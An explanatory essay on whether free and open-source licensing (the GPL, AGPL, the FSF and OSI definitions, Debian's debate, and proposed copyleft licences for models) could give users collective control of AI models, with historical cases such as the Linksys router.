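# Free and open-source licensing as a route to collective control of AI models

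## How free-software licences gave users control of programs

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and pass on to others. "Free" refers to liberty, so a free program may still cost money. The movement behind it began in the United States in the early 1980s. Its main tool is a copyright licence in which the owner of a program gives everyone permission to copy and change it, often on the condition that they give the same permission to anyone they pass it on to. Programs under such licences include the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), the Apache web server and the Firefox browser.

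Some programmers, lawyers and campaigners now hope to use free-software licensing to give users control of AI models. A few companies own most of the strongest models. Judging whether licensing could work here requires knowing what it did for software users and how much of the result had other causes.

### Stallman and the four freedoms

When Richard Stallman joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1971, its programmers routinely shared code. Anyone who saw an unfamiliar program running could ask for its source code, the text programmers write, and reuse parts of it in their own programs. Stallman's *The GNU Project* describes how this sharing ended. In 1981, a company called Symbolics hired away nearly all the lab's programmers. The lab then chose a proprietary operating system for its new computer, and users of other modern computers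 of the time had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to get even a runnable copy of the operating system. Stallman also remembered that the program controlling the lab's printer lacked features he wanted, and that someone who had the source code refused to give it to him.

On 27 September 1983 Richard Stallman announced that he would write a complete operating system compatible with Unix, which was proprietary, and call it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". He gave a moral reason in *Initial Announcement* (Stallman, 1983): "the golden rule requires that if I like a program I must share it". He resigned from MIT in January 1984 so that the university could not claim the work, and in 1985 he set up the Free Software Foundation, a charity, to fund further work.

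The project's definition of free software took a few more years to settle. In its present form, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, it consists of four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your changed versions.

The numbering starts at zero because the list had only three freedoms until about 1990, when the project added the freedom to run a program, which it considered more basic than the others.

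The GNU Project makes access to source code a precondition of freedoms 1 and 3. A programmer writes source code, and another program, a compiler, turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer carries out. Hardly anyone can read a binary, and changing one is very hard. The project therefore defines source code as the form of the program that people prefer for making changes. Under its definition of free software, you still lack freedom 1 if you have the source code but your device runs the manufacturer's modified versions and blocks yours. The project calls this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder.

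The GNU Project writes that with these freedoms, "the users (both individually and collectively) control the program". Individual control means that a user can change her own copy and run it without having to tell anyone, which is useful mainly to programmers. Collective control comes from the freedom to share changes. When one user fixes a fault, thousands of others can install the fix, and people who cannot program can pay or persuade someone who can.

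Users who dislike where a developer is taking a program can ask for a change, and if the developer refuses, they can copy the program and develop their own version, called a fork. This kind of collective control involves no voting. According to a note in the definition's revision history, freedom 3 gives nobody a right to take part in someone else's development project. Users' power over the developer is therefore mostly the power to leave, and it is weaker when leaving is harder.

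### How copyleft works

A program released as free software can still reach most of its users as proprietary software. Stallman's example is the X Window System, which drew windows on the screens of Unix machines. MIT released it under a permissive licence, which allows nearly any use, including in closed products, as long as the copyright and licence notices stay in place. (MIT and Apache 2.0 are the common permissive licences today.) Computer makers added X to their proprietary systems, in binary form only and under the usual nondisclosure agreement. Most users therefore ran a proprietary version of X, even though MIT's release was free software. According to Stallman, the developers of X did not mind, because they wanted many users and had got them.

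Putting a program in the public domain has the same weakness. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that a "middleman" can change the program and sell the result without passing on the freedoms. Stallman's remedy was copyleft, best known in the form of the GNU General Public License, or GPL. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989) sets out the whole mechanism in a few paragraphs.

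The GPL relies on ordinary copyright. A program's author owns the copyright in it, so nobody else may copy, change or distribute it without permission. The GPL grants everyone that permission, with conditions. Anyone who distributes a work containing any part of the program must license the whole work to everyone on the same terms, at no charge. Nobody may add further restrictions. Anyone who distributes a binary must also supply the source code or, in the usual case, a written offer, valid for at least three years, to provide it.

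A person who breaks the licence's terms when distributing the program loses the permission it gave him, and copyright law again prohibits him from copying the program. Arguing that the licence is void does little to help him, since without it he has no permission at all. People who received copies from him keep their rights as long as they comply with the licence, because each recipient's licence comes directly from the original owner.

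The condition attaches to distribution. A company that changes a GPL program and uses it only in its own offices owes nobody anything.

Copyleft restricts what an employer can do with a programmer's improvements to free software. The GNU Project describes a programmer who wants to contribute her improvements while her company wants to turn them into a proprietary product. Because the company may distribute the improved version only as free software, it usually releases the work rather than throw it away. The project credits copyleft with the existence of its C++ compiler. These are the project's accounts of its own licence, but the incentive is easy to see, and a permissive licence does not create it.

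The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) keeps the copyleft mechanism of the 1989 version. One of its drafters' aims was to prevent tivoization, the practice of selling devices that block modified versions of their software, which earlier versions had not clearly ruled out.

By then the movement had a second name. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), a group met in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, just after Netscape announced that it would release its browser's source code. The group wanted a label for shared development that would appeal to business and be less philosophical than "free software", and Christine Peterson suggested "open source". The Initiative, founded later that month, wrote its Open Source Definition by revising the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and has used it to approve licences ever since. Both permissive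 and copyleft licences qualify. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* forbids licences to discriminate against any person or group, or against any "field of endeavor". The GNU Project disagrees with the Initiative about values, but its freedom 0 has much the same effect, and neither body accepts a licence that bars a use because the author thinks it harmful.

### Jacobsen v. Katzer

Copyleft depends on courts treating a breach of the licence's conditions as copyright infringement, not just as a breach of contract. The difference is large for a program that costs nothing, because a breach of contract leads to a claim for damages, and it is hard to say what anyone lost. Copyright infringement can lead to an injunction, a court order to stop.

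A dispute over model-train software raised the question of whether breaking the terms of an open-source licence infringes copyright. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project whose program, DecoderPro, let hobbyists program the chips that control their trains. He released it under the Artistic License, an open-source licence less demanding than the GPL. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from DecoderPro into a competing product, leaving out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any record of its changes. The company admitted the copying but argued that the licence allowed anyone to copy, and that the terms about notices were only side promises. In 2007 a federal district court in California roughly agreed, called the licence "intentionally broad", and refused an injunction.

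In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Hochberg (2008) wrote the appeal court's opinion, which disagreed with the lower court. A licence term can be a covenant, which is a promise that accompanies the permission, or a condition, which limits the permission itself. The Artistic License grants its rights "provided that" the user does certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition, so a user who ignores it acts outside the licence and infringes copyright. Hochberg also rejected the idea that copyright law has no economic interest to protect in a free program. Jacobsen sought a benefit other than money, since the required notices lead users of the copied version back to the project, and some of them join in. Both sides had conceded at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate money damages under a contract claim, and Hochberg reasoned that such terms might well be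 meaningless if they could not be enforced by injunction.

The court held that the terms were "enforceable copyright conditions" and sent the case back for the lower court to decide on the injunction, without finding Katzer liable. The ruling concerned the Artistic License, but the GPL of 1989 also makes its grants with the words "provided that". The case established that an open-source author can sue for copyright infringement when someone ignores the licence terms. This requires a copyright in the work, which nobody in the case doubted for a program but which is an open question for the weights of a model.

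The right to sue for infringement is also limited to copyright holders and their agents, according to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance*. A customer who never received the source code therefore has to hope that one of them will act.

### The Linksys router

In June 2003 Andrew Miklas wrote to the Linux kernel developers' mailing list about the WRT54G, a popular home wireless router made by Linksys. He did not own one, but he had downloaded its firmware (the router's built-in software) from the company's website and extracted its contents. He found Linux inside, together with BusyBox, a set of small utilities also under the GPL. The website did not offer the source code or mention the licence. Miklas (2003), in *Linksys WRT54G and the GPL*, added that a Linksys employee had confirmed four weeks earlier that the router used Linux, and had since stopped answering his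 emails. Colm MacCárthaigh, a network engineer, replied that he had found the same problem in a Dell router, raised it with Dell's lawyers, and received a CD with the source code six weeks later.

Linksys took longer. Cisco had just bought the company, which now faced a coalition of copyright holders in the router's software, coordinated by the Free Software Foundation. That September, Turner and Kuhn, the Foundation's compliance engineer and its executive director, asked other copyright holders to join, arguing that separate lawsuits would make compliance harder to get. Kuhn (2016) later described the negotiations. After months of talks, Linksys admitted that the software had come from Broadcom, the maker of the router's chips. At a meeting on 13 October 2003, attended by most of Broadcom's executives, they offered to comply with the GPL if the coalition did not press them for the source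 code of the wireless driver, which operates the radio. They feared a fight with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator. The coalition accepted, though Kuhn has since wondered whether it should have.

By early 2004 Linksys had published what the Software Freedom Conservancy's *The Strategic GPL Enforcement Initiative* calls an "almost-GPL-compliant" source release. The Conservancy is a charity that enforces the GPL and now employs Kuhn. In January 2004 volunteers started a project called OpenWrt from that release, and the first code they checked in was the source the coalition had been reviewing. They have since adapted OpenWrt to almost every major wireless router, and its version history lists a release in July 2026. *A build system aimed at license compliance* (Edge, 2026) reports that the Conservancy played a large part in developing the OpenWrt One, a router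 built for OpenWrt.

*Linux on Linksys Wi-Fi Routers*, by Ewing, describes how users could change the router's software. They downloaded about 145 megabytes from the Linksys site, including the compiler and other tools for the router's processor. After setting up the tools by following the instructions, they chose options from a menu and typed "make". This produced a single file, which they uploaded through the router's own web page. The router cost under $100 and had 16 megabytes of memory. Hobbyists soon added encrypted remote login, virtual private networks, bandwidth management and a way to link routers into larger networks, and new builds were appearing daily.

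The GPL partly explains this. Version 2, which covers Linux, requires a distributor to include the scripts that control compilation and installation, so the volunteers received code they could build. The other reason is that copying the code was free, an ordinary home computer could rebuild it, and a few people working in their spare time could do enough to make the result worth installing. Nobody had to pay again for the years of work that had gone into Linux. Once the volunteers had a copy of the code, they no longer needed Linksys.

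But OpenWrt may make GPL enforcement look more effective than it usually is, because Kuhn himself thinks it may be the most successful case so far. When Ewing wrote, Belkin, Buffalo and Asus were selling routers with Linux inside and had released no source code. The Software Freedom Conservancy sued fourteen companies over BusyBox in 2009 and got all fourteen to comply. One of the source releases, for some Samsung televisions, became the starting point for another volunteer project, SamyGo. Yet the Conservancy reports that such projects are "exceedingly rare" even where it has obtained the code. A source release makes a fork possible, but someone still has to want to do the work. The Conservancy also reports that by 2020 many manufacturers were daring it to sue.

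### Programs that never leave the server

The router contained a copy of the program, and distributing that copy triggered the duty to release the source. A company that offers hosted access runs a program on its own computers and lets the public use it over a network. It distributes no copies, so the ordinary GPL does not require it to release its source. The company can improve a GPL program, build a business on the improved version and keep the improvements to itself. The preamble to the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), reproduced in *Reading AGPL* (2021), describes this outcome as a failure of the cooperation that the GPL normally brings about.

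The Free Software Foundation published version 3 of the AGPL in November 2007. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains that it is GPL version 3 with one added requirement: anyone who runs a modified version on a server and lets other people interact with it must let them download that version's source code. The Open Source Initiative approved the licence. One participant in the mailing-list thread *Affero Licence/AGPL* objected, asking whether the Initiative now disapproved of section 117 of the US Copyright Act, which gives the owner of a copy of a program a limited right to adapt it for their own use. The objection has some force, since the AGPL regulates running a program on one's own machine, which the older licences had not regulated.

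The AGPL gives users of a service its code, so they can run the service elsewhere, but it doesn't give them the company's computers or data. It also places no obligation on a company that runs the program unchanged. This gap bothered MongoDB, which had released its database of the same name under the AGPL, because cloud providers could sell the database as a service and owe MongoDB nothing. In October 2018 the company moved new versions to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone who offers the program as a service must publish the source code of the entire service under the SSPL, including the software for management, monitoring, backup and hosting. The Open Source Initiative never approved the SSPL, and in 2021 it declared the licence not open source because it takes away the right to use the program in any field of endeavour. MongoDB could make the change on its own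 because it controlled the rights to the code, but versions already released under the AGPL remained free software.

| Licence | A company distributes a changed copy | It runs a changed copy as a service | It runs an unchanged copy as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keeps the notices | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| GPL | Releases the source on the same terms | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
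| AGPL | Releases the source on the same terms | Offers the changed source to the service's users | Owes nothing |
| SSPL | Releases the source on the same terms | Releases the source of the whole service | Releases the source of the whole service |

Hosted access matters even more for AI models than it did for databases, because it is how most people use the most capable ones.

### What an AI model consists of

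Anyone with a program's source code and the tools to compile it can make the program again. An AI model has more parts. *Open Source and AI*, by inno3, lists code, data, weights and a pipeline, and notes that most of these fall under their own legal regimes, but that none quite fits the weights. The code is ordinary software that describes the model's structure, trains the model and runs it. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model behaves. A computer, not a programmer, calculates them from the training data, following a procedure that fixes the order of the data, the settings and the stages of training.

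Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. It starts with random weights and a very large body of data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, and the computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Doing this for a leading model costs far more than any volunteer project can spend. Fine-tuning trains the finished weights further on a much smaller body of data, for instance to make the model follow instructions or handle medical questions. Anyone who has the weights can do it without the original data. Inference means running the trained model. For each request, the computer uses the weights to calculate an output from the input, without changing the weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of the Linksys download, and all of it normally has to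 be in fast memory while the model runs.

Model weights fit badly into the old categories of source code and binary. They resemble a binary because nobody can read them and a machine produced them from something else. inno3 reports that people in the open-source world draw this analogy, treating the training data and scripts as the source code. But weights are also what most people start from when they want to change a model, which is how the GNU Project defines source code. People therefore dispute whether a free model must come with its training data.

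### The parts of collective control

Judging by the history of free software, users would need to be able to do five things to control a model both individually and collectively.

1. Run the model, for their own purposes, on a computer that they or someone they trust controls. This is freedom 0 with the hardware added. The definition of free software could leave the hardware out, because people who wanted a program generally had a machine that would run it.

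2. Change the model and use the changed version. The owner of a WRT54G could do this with a home computer, except for the wireless driver.

3. Keep shared improvements shared, so that nobody can take the common work, improve it and close it off. Copyleft does this for programs that people distribute, and the AGPL for many that they host. Neither limits who profits. An essay in the online magazine Bot Populi argues that the freedom to reuse has helped large firms to concentrate wealth and power, and that AI companies now draw on freely licensed work while giving little back.

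4. Decide what is built next. Free software has no general procedure for this. The people who do the work decide, and others can fork. For a program that has often been good enough, because the next version starts from the code of the last one. The next model may need a new round of pretraining, and then the decision falls to whoever can pay for it.

5. Restrain harmful use. Free-software licences leave this out on purpose, since freedom 0 covers any purpose whatever, and the restraint has to come from somewhere else. With the WRT54G it came from radio law. Fear of the FCC kept the wireless driver closed, and even so, Ewing showed readers how to triple the router's transmitting power with a command that Linksys had supplied in binary form, and warned them that doing so might be illegal where they lived.

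## Whether a free model must include its training data

A free program must come with its source code, but it is less clear what a developer must release for a model to be free. Users cannot tell from the weights alone what data the model was trained on, nor can they use the weights alone to retrain it without some of that data. The Free Software Foundation concludes that a free model must come with its training data, but the Open Source Initiative accepts a detailed description of the data when the developer cannot share it.

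### The Free Software Foundation's criteria

The Free Software Foundation published a statement in October 2024 on "machine learning applications", a term it prefers because it doubts that such systems have any intelligence. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the statement's main condition, that "all its training data and the related scripts for processing it" must give every user the four freedoms. Publishing the data is not enough to meet this condition. If anyone may read the articles a model was trained on but nobody may sell or alter copies of them, the model is not free under this condition.

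The statement also considers data that a developer has a good moral reason to withhold, such as medical records. The Foundation would still call the application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software parts would have to be free, and the application would have to come in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both. This is a concession, because the Foundation normally treats nonfree software as a wrong done to its users. A reply defending the Open Source Initiative, in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, called it an admission that something can lack freedom and still be ethically acceptable.

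Zoë Kooyman, the Foundation's executive director, and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing manager, continued the work at FOSDEM, a yearly free-software conference, in 2025. Their slides, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, list as known that the training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as add to its training. Their reason was that, as far as they knew, further training could not remove a bias that a model had already learned. But they also listed this among their open questions, so it is weak evidence.

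The Free Software Foundation speakers argued that large language models should not set the standard, because many other machine-learning systems use manageable amounts of data. They wanted a rule that would last forty years, and they insisted that an application is either free or nonfree. An audience member asked about a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which must be trained on such images. Kooyman and Siewicz agreed that a nonfree system might be justifiable in a case like that, but left the question open. They did not want to soften the criterion, because a strict one might push developers to find methods that need no private data.

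Before a free version of Java existed, a program written in Java could be free itself but still depend on nonfree software. The Free Software Foundation called such programs "free but trapped". A model might be trapped in the same way if the law forbids anyone to share its training data.

The Foundation's demands in 2026 were more concrete. It had received a settlement notice in Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright suit over books that the AI company Anthropic used in training. According to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the Foundation was concerned that the books included a biography of Stallman to which it holds the copyright. In March, it asked developers to "share complete training inputs with every user", together with the model, the training settings and the source code, according to Briefly's *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*. The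 Foundation can license only its own book to the public, and Anthropic could hardly distribute the others without their owners' permission.

The same four items appear in a Foundation post from April 2026, written mainly to reject licences that forbid harmful uses. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the list. The list is the Foundation's clearest statement of what users need, but still not a finished definition. At FOSDEM, the speakers had said the work would not take years. The Foundation's catalogue, in Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team*, rates only the software part of these applications and describes the criteria as work in progress.

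### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 people from 27 countries. The Open Source Initiative took over the four freedoms and made them depend on access to the "preferred form to make modifications". For machine learning, this form has three parts:

- Data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.
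- The complete source code for preparing the data, training the system and running it.
- The parameters, meaning the weights and other settings.

The data information must describe where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, including any data the developer cannot share. It must also list where to find the data that is public or for sale. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes. The last column of the table below applies the Foundation's criteria to each class.

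| Class of data | What the Initiative asks of the developer | Could the model be free for the Foundation? |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it | Yes |
| Public: others can inspect it while it stays online | Say where it is | No, unless its licence also gives the four freedoms |
| Obtainable, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it | No, unless its licence also gives the four freedoms |
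| Unshareable, such as personal records | Describe it in detail | No, though using the model may be excusable |

The duty to share open data comes from these answers, while the definition itself requires only descriptions and lists. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) later summarizes the requirement as "either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was built". This leaves the rule seriously loose for one meant to draw a firm line, because a developer who could share its data and prefers to describe it would comply with the definition's text and the summary, but not with the answers.

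The Initiative usually cites medical AI to argue that releasing the data itself cannot be compulsory. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records without agreeing to let everyone read them. But few well-known models depend on medical records, and copyright affects far more of them. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who worked on copyright reform, writes in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* that the European Union, Japan and Singapore all have exceptions that let developers copy protected works to train AI. The European exceptions do not let developers put those works online for others.

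Under an EU copyright exception, a developer can legally train a model on web pages whose owners have reserved all rights but not opted out of training, but it can't legally publish those pages as a dataset. If the developer says which version of each page it took, when, and how it processed the text, another developer can legally collect the same pages under the same exception. Copying also has to be legal in only one country, whereas a dataset on the internet has to be legal wherever people can download it. Even old works are risky to publish. The first version of Mickey Mouse, for example, is in the public domain in the United States but still under copyright in Germany because of an 1892 treaty.

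The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about a draft of the definition, adds practical examples. Pythia, one of the most openly documented language models, was trained on a dataset called the Pile. The Pile's hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan. The Initiative asks what would happen to applications already using a model if the model were open source only while its dataset stayed online. Some training methods never create a dataset. In federated learning, many computers each train on their own data and send back only the changes to the model.

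The Foundation's consistent answer is that if the law stops a developer from sharing the data, the model is nonfree and the law is to blame. Reda replies that only the makers of proprietary models would then benefit from exceptions that lawmakers wrote for everyone. Each is right about what follows from the other's rule, but they disagree about which result is worse.

The open-source label also has practical value because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some of its requirements, as the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out. A loose definition could therefore extend legal advantages to developers who disclose little. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a legal commentary, supports the Initiative's approach to data but raises the question of what counts as a "sufficiently detailed" description of it. No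 one is responsible for deciding this, since the Initiative does not review individual systems, and the only conclusive test of a description would be to train a model from it.

The Open Source Initiative promised in 2025 to develop the definition as technology and practice changed, but version 1.0 was still current at the beginning of December 2026. The Initiative invited people to Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026 to examine the definition's effects (*Open Source AI Salon*, 2026), an event it describes as the first in a series on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

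### Debian's withdrawn proposal

Debian must decide what counts as free because only software that meets its Free Software Guidelines may enter "main", the central section of its archive. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a project-wide vote on models released under a free licence without the original training data or training program. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records the proposal, which eight other developers seconded. Under the proposal, such models would not meet the guidelines and could not enter main. Zhou left open whether Debian's "non-free" section could carry them, and he thanked the companies that release models under permissive licences, calling this generous. According to an appendix from Debian, some of these models may meet the Open Source Initiative's definition but not the proposal's standard.

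The discussion soon raised problems that the proposal had not settled. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025), a commenter on the news site LWN, collected several. Ian Jackson, one of the participants, read the text as requiring the training data to be in main. Another, Stefano Zacchiroli, had asked whether Debian should put huge datasets into its packages, host them separately or merely link to them. It was also unclear how to treat data that the public can read but Debian may not redistribute, such as prose that a developer used under American fair use doctrine. Training programs raised a similar difficulty, because many of them need CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for its chips, even where the finished model runs without it.

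Thorsten Glaser, who opposes generative AI, wrote a rival draft. geofft found it more lenient in one respect than Zhou's proposal as Jackson read it. If Debian could redistribute the training data but the data was not free, Glaser would have admitted the model to Debian's existing "contrib" section, which holds free programs that depend on nonfree ones. This is close to the Foundation's idea of a trapped program. Glaser was stricter on everything else, and wanted to treat a model's output as derived from its training data, which would have kept any program written with the help of a nonfree model out of main.

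Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025. In a message quoted in *Re: General Resolution* (2025), Zhou had called it mature but thought the alternatives were premature, and did not want to give people with other views only a few weeks to write them. The withdrawal notice said the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Russ Allbery (2025) agreed in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, and admitted that he too had thought it through less thoroughly than he had supposed.

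In August 2026, Debian voted on how contributors may use language models in their own work (*General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian*, 2026). Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that they may use them if they take responsibility for the results. The vote did not decide what a model needs to enter main.

### The preferred form for changing a model

Bruce Perens, who co-founded the Open Source Initiative and wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks AI does not need a separate definition. FOSS Force quotes his rule that a system's software and training data must both comply with the original definition, because "the training data is the source code". The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the same view and calls the Initiative's AI definition terrible. A year after its release, Perens and Amanda Brock, the head of the trade body OpenUK, told FOSS Force (2025) that they still did not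 support it.

Perens compares training to compiling, and the comparison is strongest for changes to what a model learned in pretraining. Suppose a model favours one company's products because its training data was full of that company's advertising. Nobody can find the advertising in the weights and delete it. Further training may suppress the bias, but the direct remedy is to remove the advertisements from the data and train again. A participant in the forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* concluded that for many changes data is the only form available, so it must be the preferred one. The same participant found an inconsistency in the Initiative's answers, which promise that others can develop a model further with "the same information as the original developers", although those developers had the data itself, which contains more information than a description of it.

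Studying a model may also require its training data. The Initiative itself gives the example of Olmo, a language model that the research institute Ai2 released with its full dataset and copies of the weights from different points in training. Researchers added new facts to the data and watched the model memorise and forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

The argument for the weights is that most people who change a model start from them, and "preferred form" refers to what people prefer to work with, whatever the model was made from. The comparison with compiling is also weak. A programmer who loses a binary can rebuild it from the source in a few minutes, but a developer who loses the weights would have to pay to train the model again, even with the data, and according to the Initiative even a system's creators find training hard to repeat reliably.

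Another, weaker argument for the weights comes from a participant in the thread *Training data access*, who said that a trained model is unlike a binary because its calculations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the data. But a processor also follows a binary's instructions exactly, and people still want the source code because they cannot tell from the instructions why the program does what it does.

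The preferred form for changing a model is best taken to include both its weights and its training data, because the choice depends on the change. People prefer the weights for teaching it a new task, and the data and training code for removing something it should never have learned. Source code serves for nearly every change to a program, but Kooyman and Siewicz wrote on one of their slides that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent. The Initiative's definition likewise puts data information, code and parameters together. The two organisations agree on more than their quarrel suggests, but they still disagree about whether a description can replace data that nobody is allowed to share.

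A good description of the training data can replace the data for some purposes. A hospital could use one to assemble records of the same structure from its own patients and train a comparable model, which may suit it better than the original. But if the original model keeps missing a certain disease, the hospital cannot look through the original records to find out why. A description is therefore more useful for rebuilding a model than for studying it, and freedom 1 covers both. This supports the Foundation's view of what "free" should mean, but it does not show that a community should refuse to use models released without their training data, and the Foundation does not say that it should.

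Training data matters most for collective control when users want to decide what is built next. People who have only the weights can adapt the model they received. People who also have the data and the code can use them to train a new model, if they can pay for the computing.

### Sixteen open releases without the data recipe

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, distinguishes open weights from open source in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Its August 2026 analysis of sixteen notable open releases found that none included the "data recipe" that the Initiative's definition requires.

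The chart is slightly confusing because Mozilla prints the count beside the ten points of the Initiative's older definition, which is for software and doesn't mention training data. The requirement comes from the 2024 definition for AI. The result also applies only to the sixteen releases that Mozilla counted as notable. Complete releases exist outside that group. Mozilla mentions in its introduction a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, and Olmo also came with its data.

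The Initiative had warned that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, but its milder requirement has not let in any of these sixteen models. One likely reason is that it makes allowances for developers who cannot share their data, while many others choose not to disclose anything about it. The Initiative has pointed out that openness about sources can be a disadvantage. The makers of the Pile published their dataset and faced a copyright complaint, whereas proving what a secretive company trained on is difficult and expensive. A detailed list of sources carries much of the same risk, since copyright owners can use it to see where to look.

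## Proposals to extend copyleft to AI models

The companies that keep their training data secret collected much of it from people who had published their work for others to share. Programmers who use copyleft have a particular grievance, because they had set a condition on sharing. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that, of the popular code-writing models it examined, only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude copyleft programs from the training data. According to inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, Katzy and colleagues found that about 16 million of the 171 million comments they examined from the tops of code files in training datasets declared a strong copyleft licence such as the GPL.

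### The case for a duty to share back

A programmer who releases her code under the GPL lets anyone build on it if they pass on the same freedoms. A company that trains a model on that code gets a model that can write similar programs, and it can sell access to the model without distributing any of her code. She gets back no source code, weights or account of how the company used her work. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Open Source For You that AI companies had benefited from open-source code but "their resulting models are not really open" (*Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*).

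People who publish models have a similar complaint. Moming Duan, a computer scientist who drafts licences for models, pointed out that Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model to improve other models. Yet a company can train a proprietary model on an open model's output, a method called distillation, without crediting the open model's makers. Duan called this unfair in *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review* (2025).

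There is also a practical argument that does not depend on fairness. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, report that less information has been openly available online since authors and publishers began defending their work against AI companies, and that people are most likely to withhold the most valuable material. A licence that guaranteed something in return might persuade some of them to keep publishing. Copyleft kept programmers' improvements open when their employers would otherwise have made them proprietary, and a condition attached to training data could in principle do the same for other work.

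### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) proposed the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence, a licence for open-source code whose duties would pass to any generative model trained on that code. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* reported in June 2026 that nobody had issued a finalised text of the licence.

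The CCAI duty begins when a developer trains a generative model on code under the licence. CCAI would treat the model as a work derived from the code, as the GPL treats a program that contains GPL code. Under the GPL, however, the duty begins only when a developer distributes a copy. Open Source For You describes the CCAI duty as applying to anyone who uses the code for training. If the final text follows that description, a company that keeps its model on its own servers will have the same duty as one that releases it.

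The developer would have to publish the model's architecture and training data. *Хватит халявы* (roughly "No more freebies"; Antipov, 2026), the most detailed press account of the proposal, names the same two items. Neither account mentions the weights. A licence that treats the model as a derived work would presumably put the weights under the same terms, but the text needs to make this explicit, because a user with only the architecture and the data would have to pay for pretraining before she could run the model. If "training data" means all of it, CCAI would require more than the Open Source Initiative's definition does, and developers would face the same copyright obstacle as under the Free Software Foundation's criteria.

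Shanklin and colleagues judge the licence legally feasible under present copyright law only if training is not fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Copyleft depends on this because a developer who needs no permission to train on the code has no reason to accept the licence's terms. The condition is hard to meet, because US courts have so far tended to accept training where the output does not replace the original work, according to the summary of decisions in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

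The CCAI paper compares ordinary software with AI and finds three policy benefits. Programmers would gain some control over how AI developers use their code. Developers of open models could use CCAI code freely while closed companies could not, so developers would have more reason to be open as the stock of such code grew. And a company could no longer publish the weights, withhold the data and settings, and advertise the result as open, a practice known as open-washing.

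*The case for contextual copyleft* identifies misuse as the main risk. Anyone can use a published model to write convincing phishing emails, whereas a published software library does little by itself. CCAI, like other copyleft licences, does not itself regulate harmful use. In the journal version of the paper, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) therefore call complementary regulation "essential" and consider the licence viable only alongside it. Antipov reports that they mean measures such as the European Union's ban on AI systems that manipulate or deceive people. That ban works best against identifiable companies. It would be less effective against anonymous individuals who have downloaded the weights, and a copyleft licence would lead to more such downloads.

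### Three designs that start from the model

Duan and his colleagues wrote the ModelGo family of licences with help from a law firm. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes nine ready-made versions, which combine options as Creative Commons licences do. Two are copyleft, and one of those also forbids commercial use, which open-source licences may not do. Duan later renamed the other one Attribution-ShareAlike.

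*[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License, Version 2.0* (Duan, 2025) counts hosted access to a model as distribution, even if the model is unmodified. Anyone who distributes the model or a derived version must give recipients its source form, meaning the form people prefer for modifying and reproducing it, and must license derived versions on the same terms. The licensed materials include the weights and the code for running the model and preparing data, but not training datasets.

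Duan and colleagues tested their copyleft licence with a program that checks licences against a description of how someone built a model. The program reported a duty to disclose the source when a company sold hosted access to a model under their licence. It reported no such duty for an unmodified model under the AGPL. Because the drafters also wrote the program's rules, the test shows that the licence matches their intentions, but a court might still read it differently.

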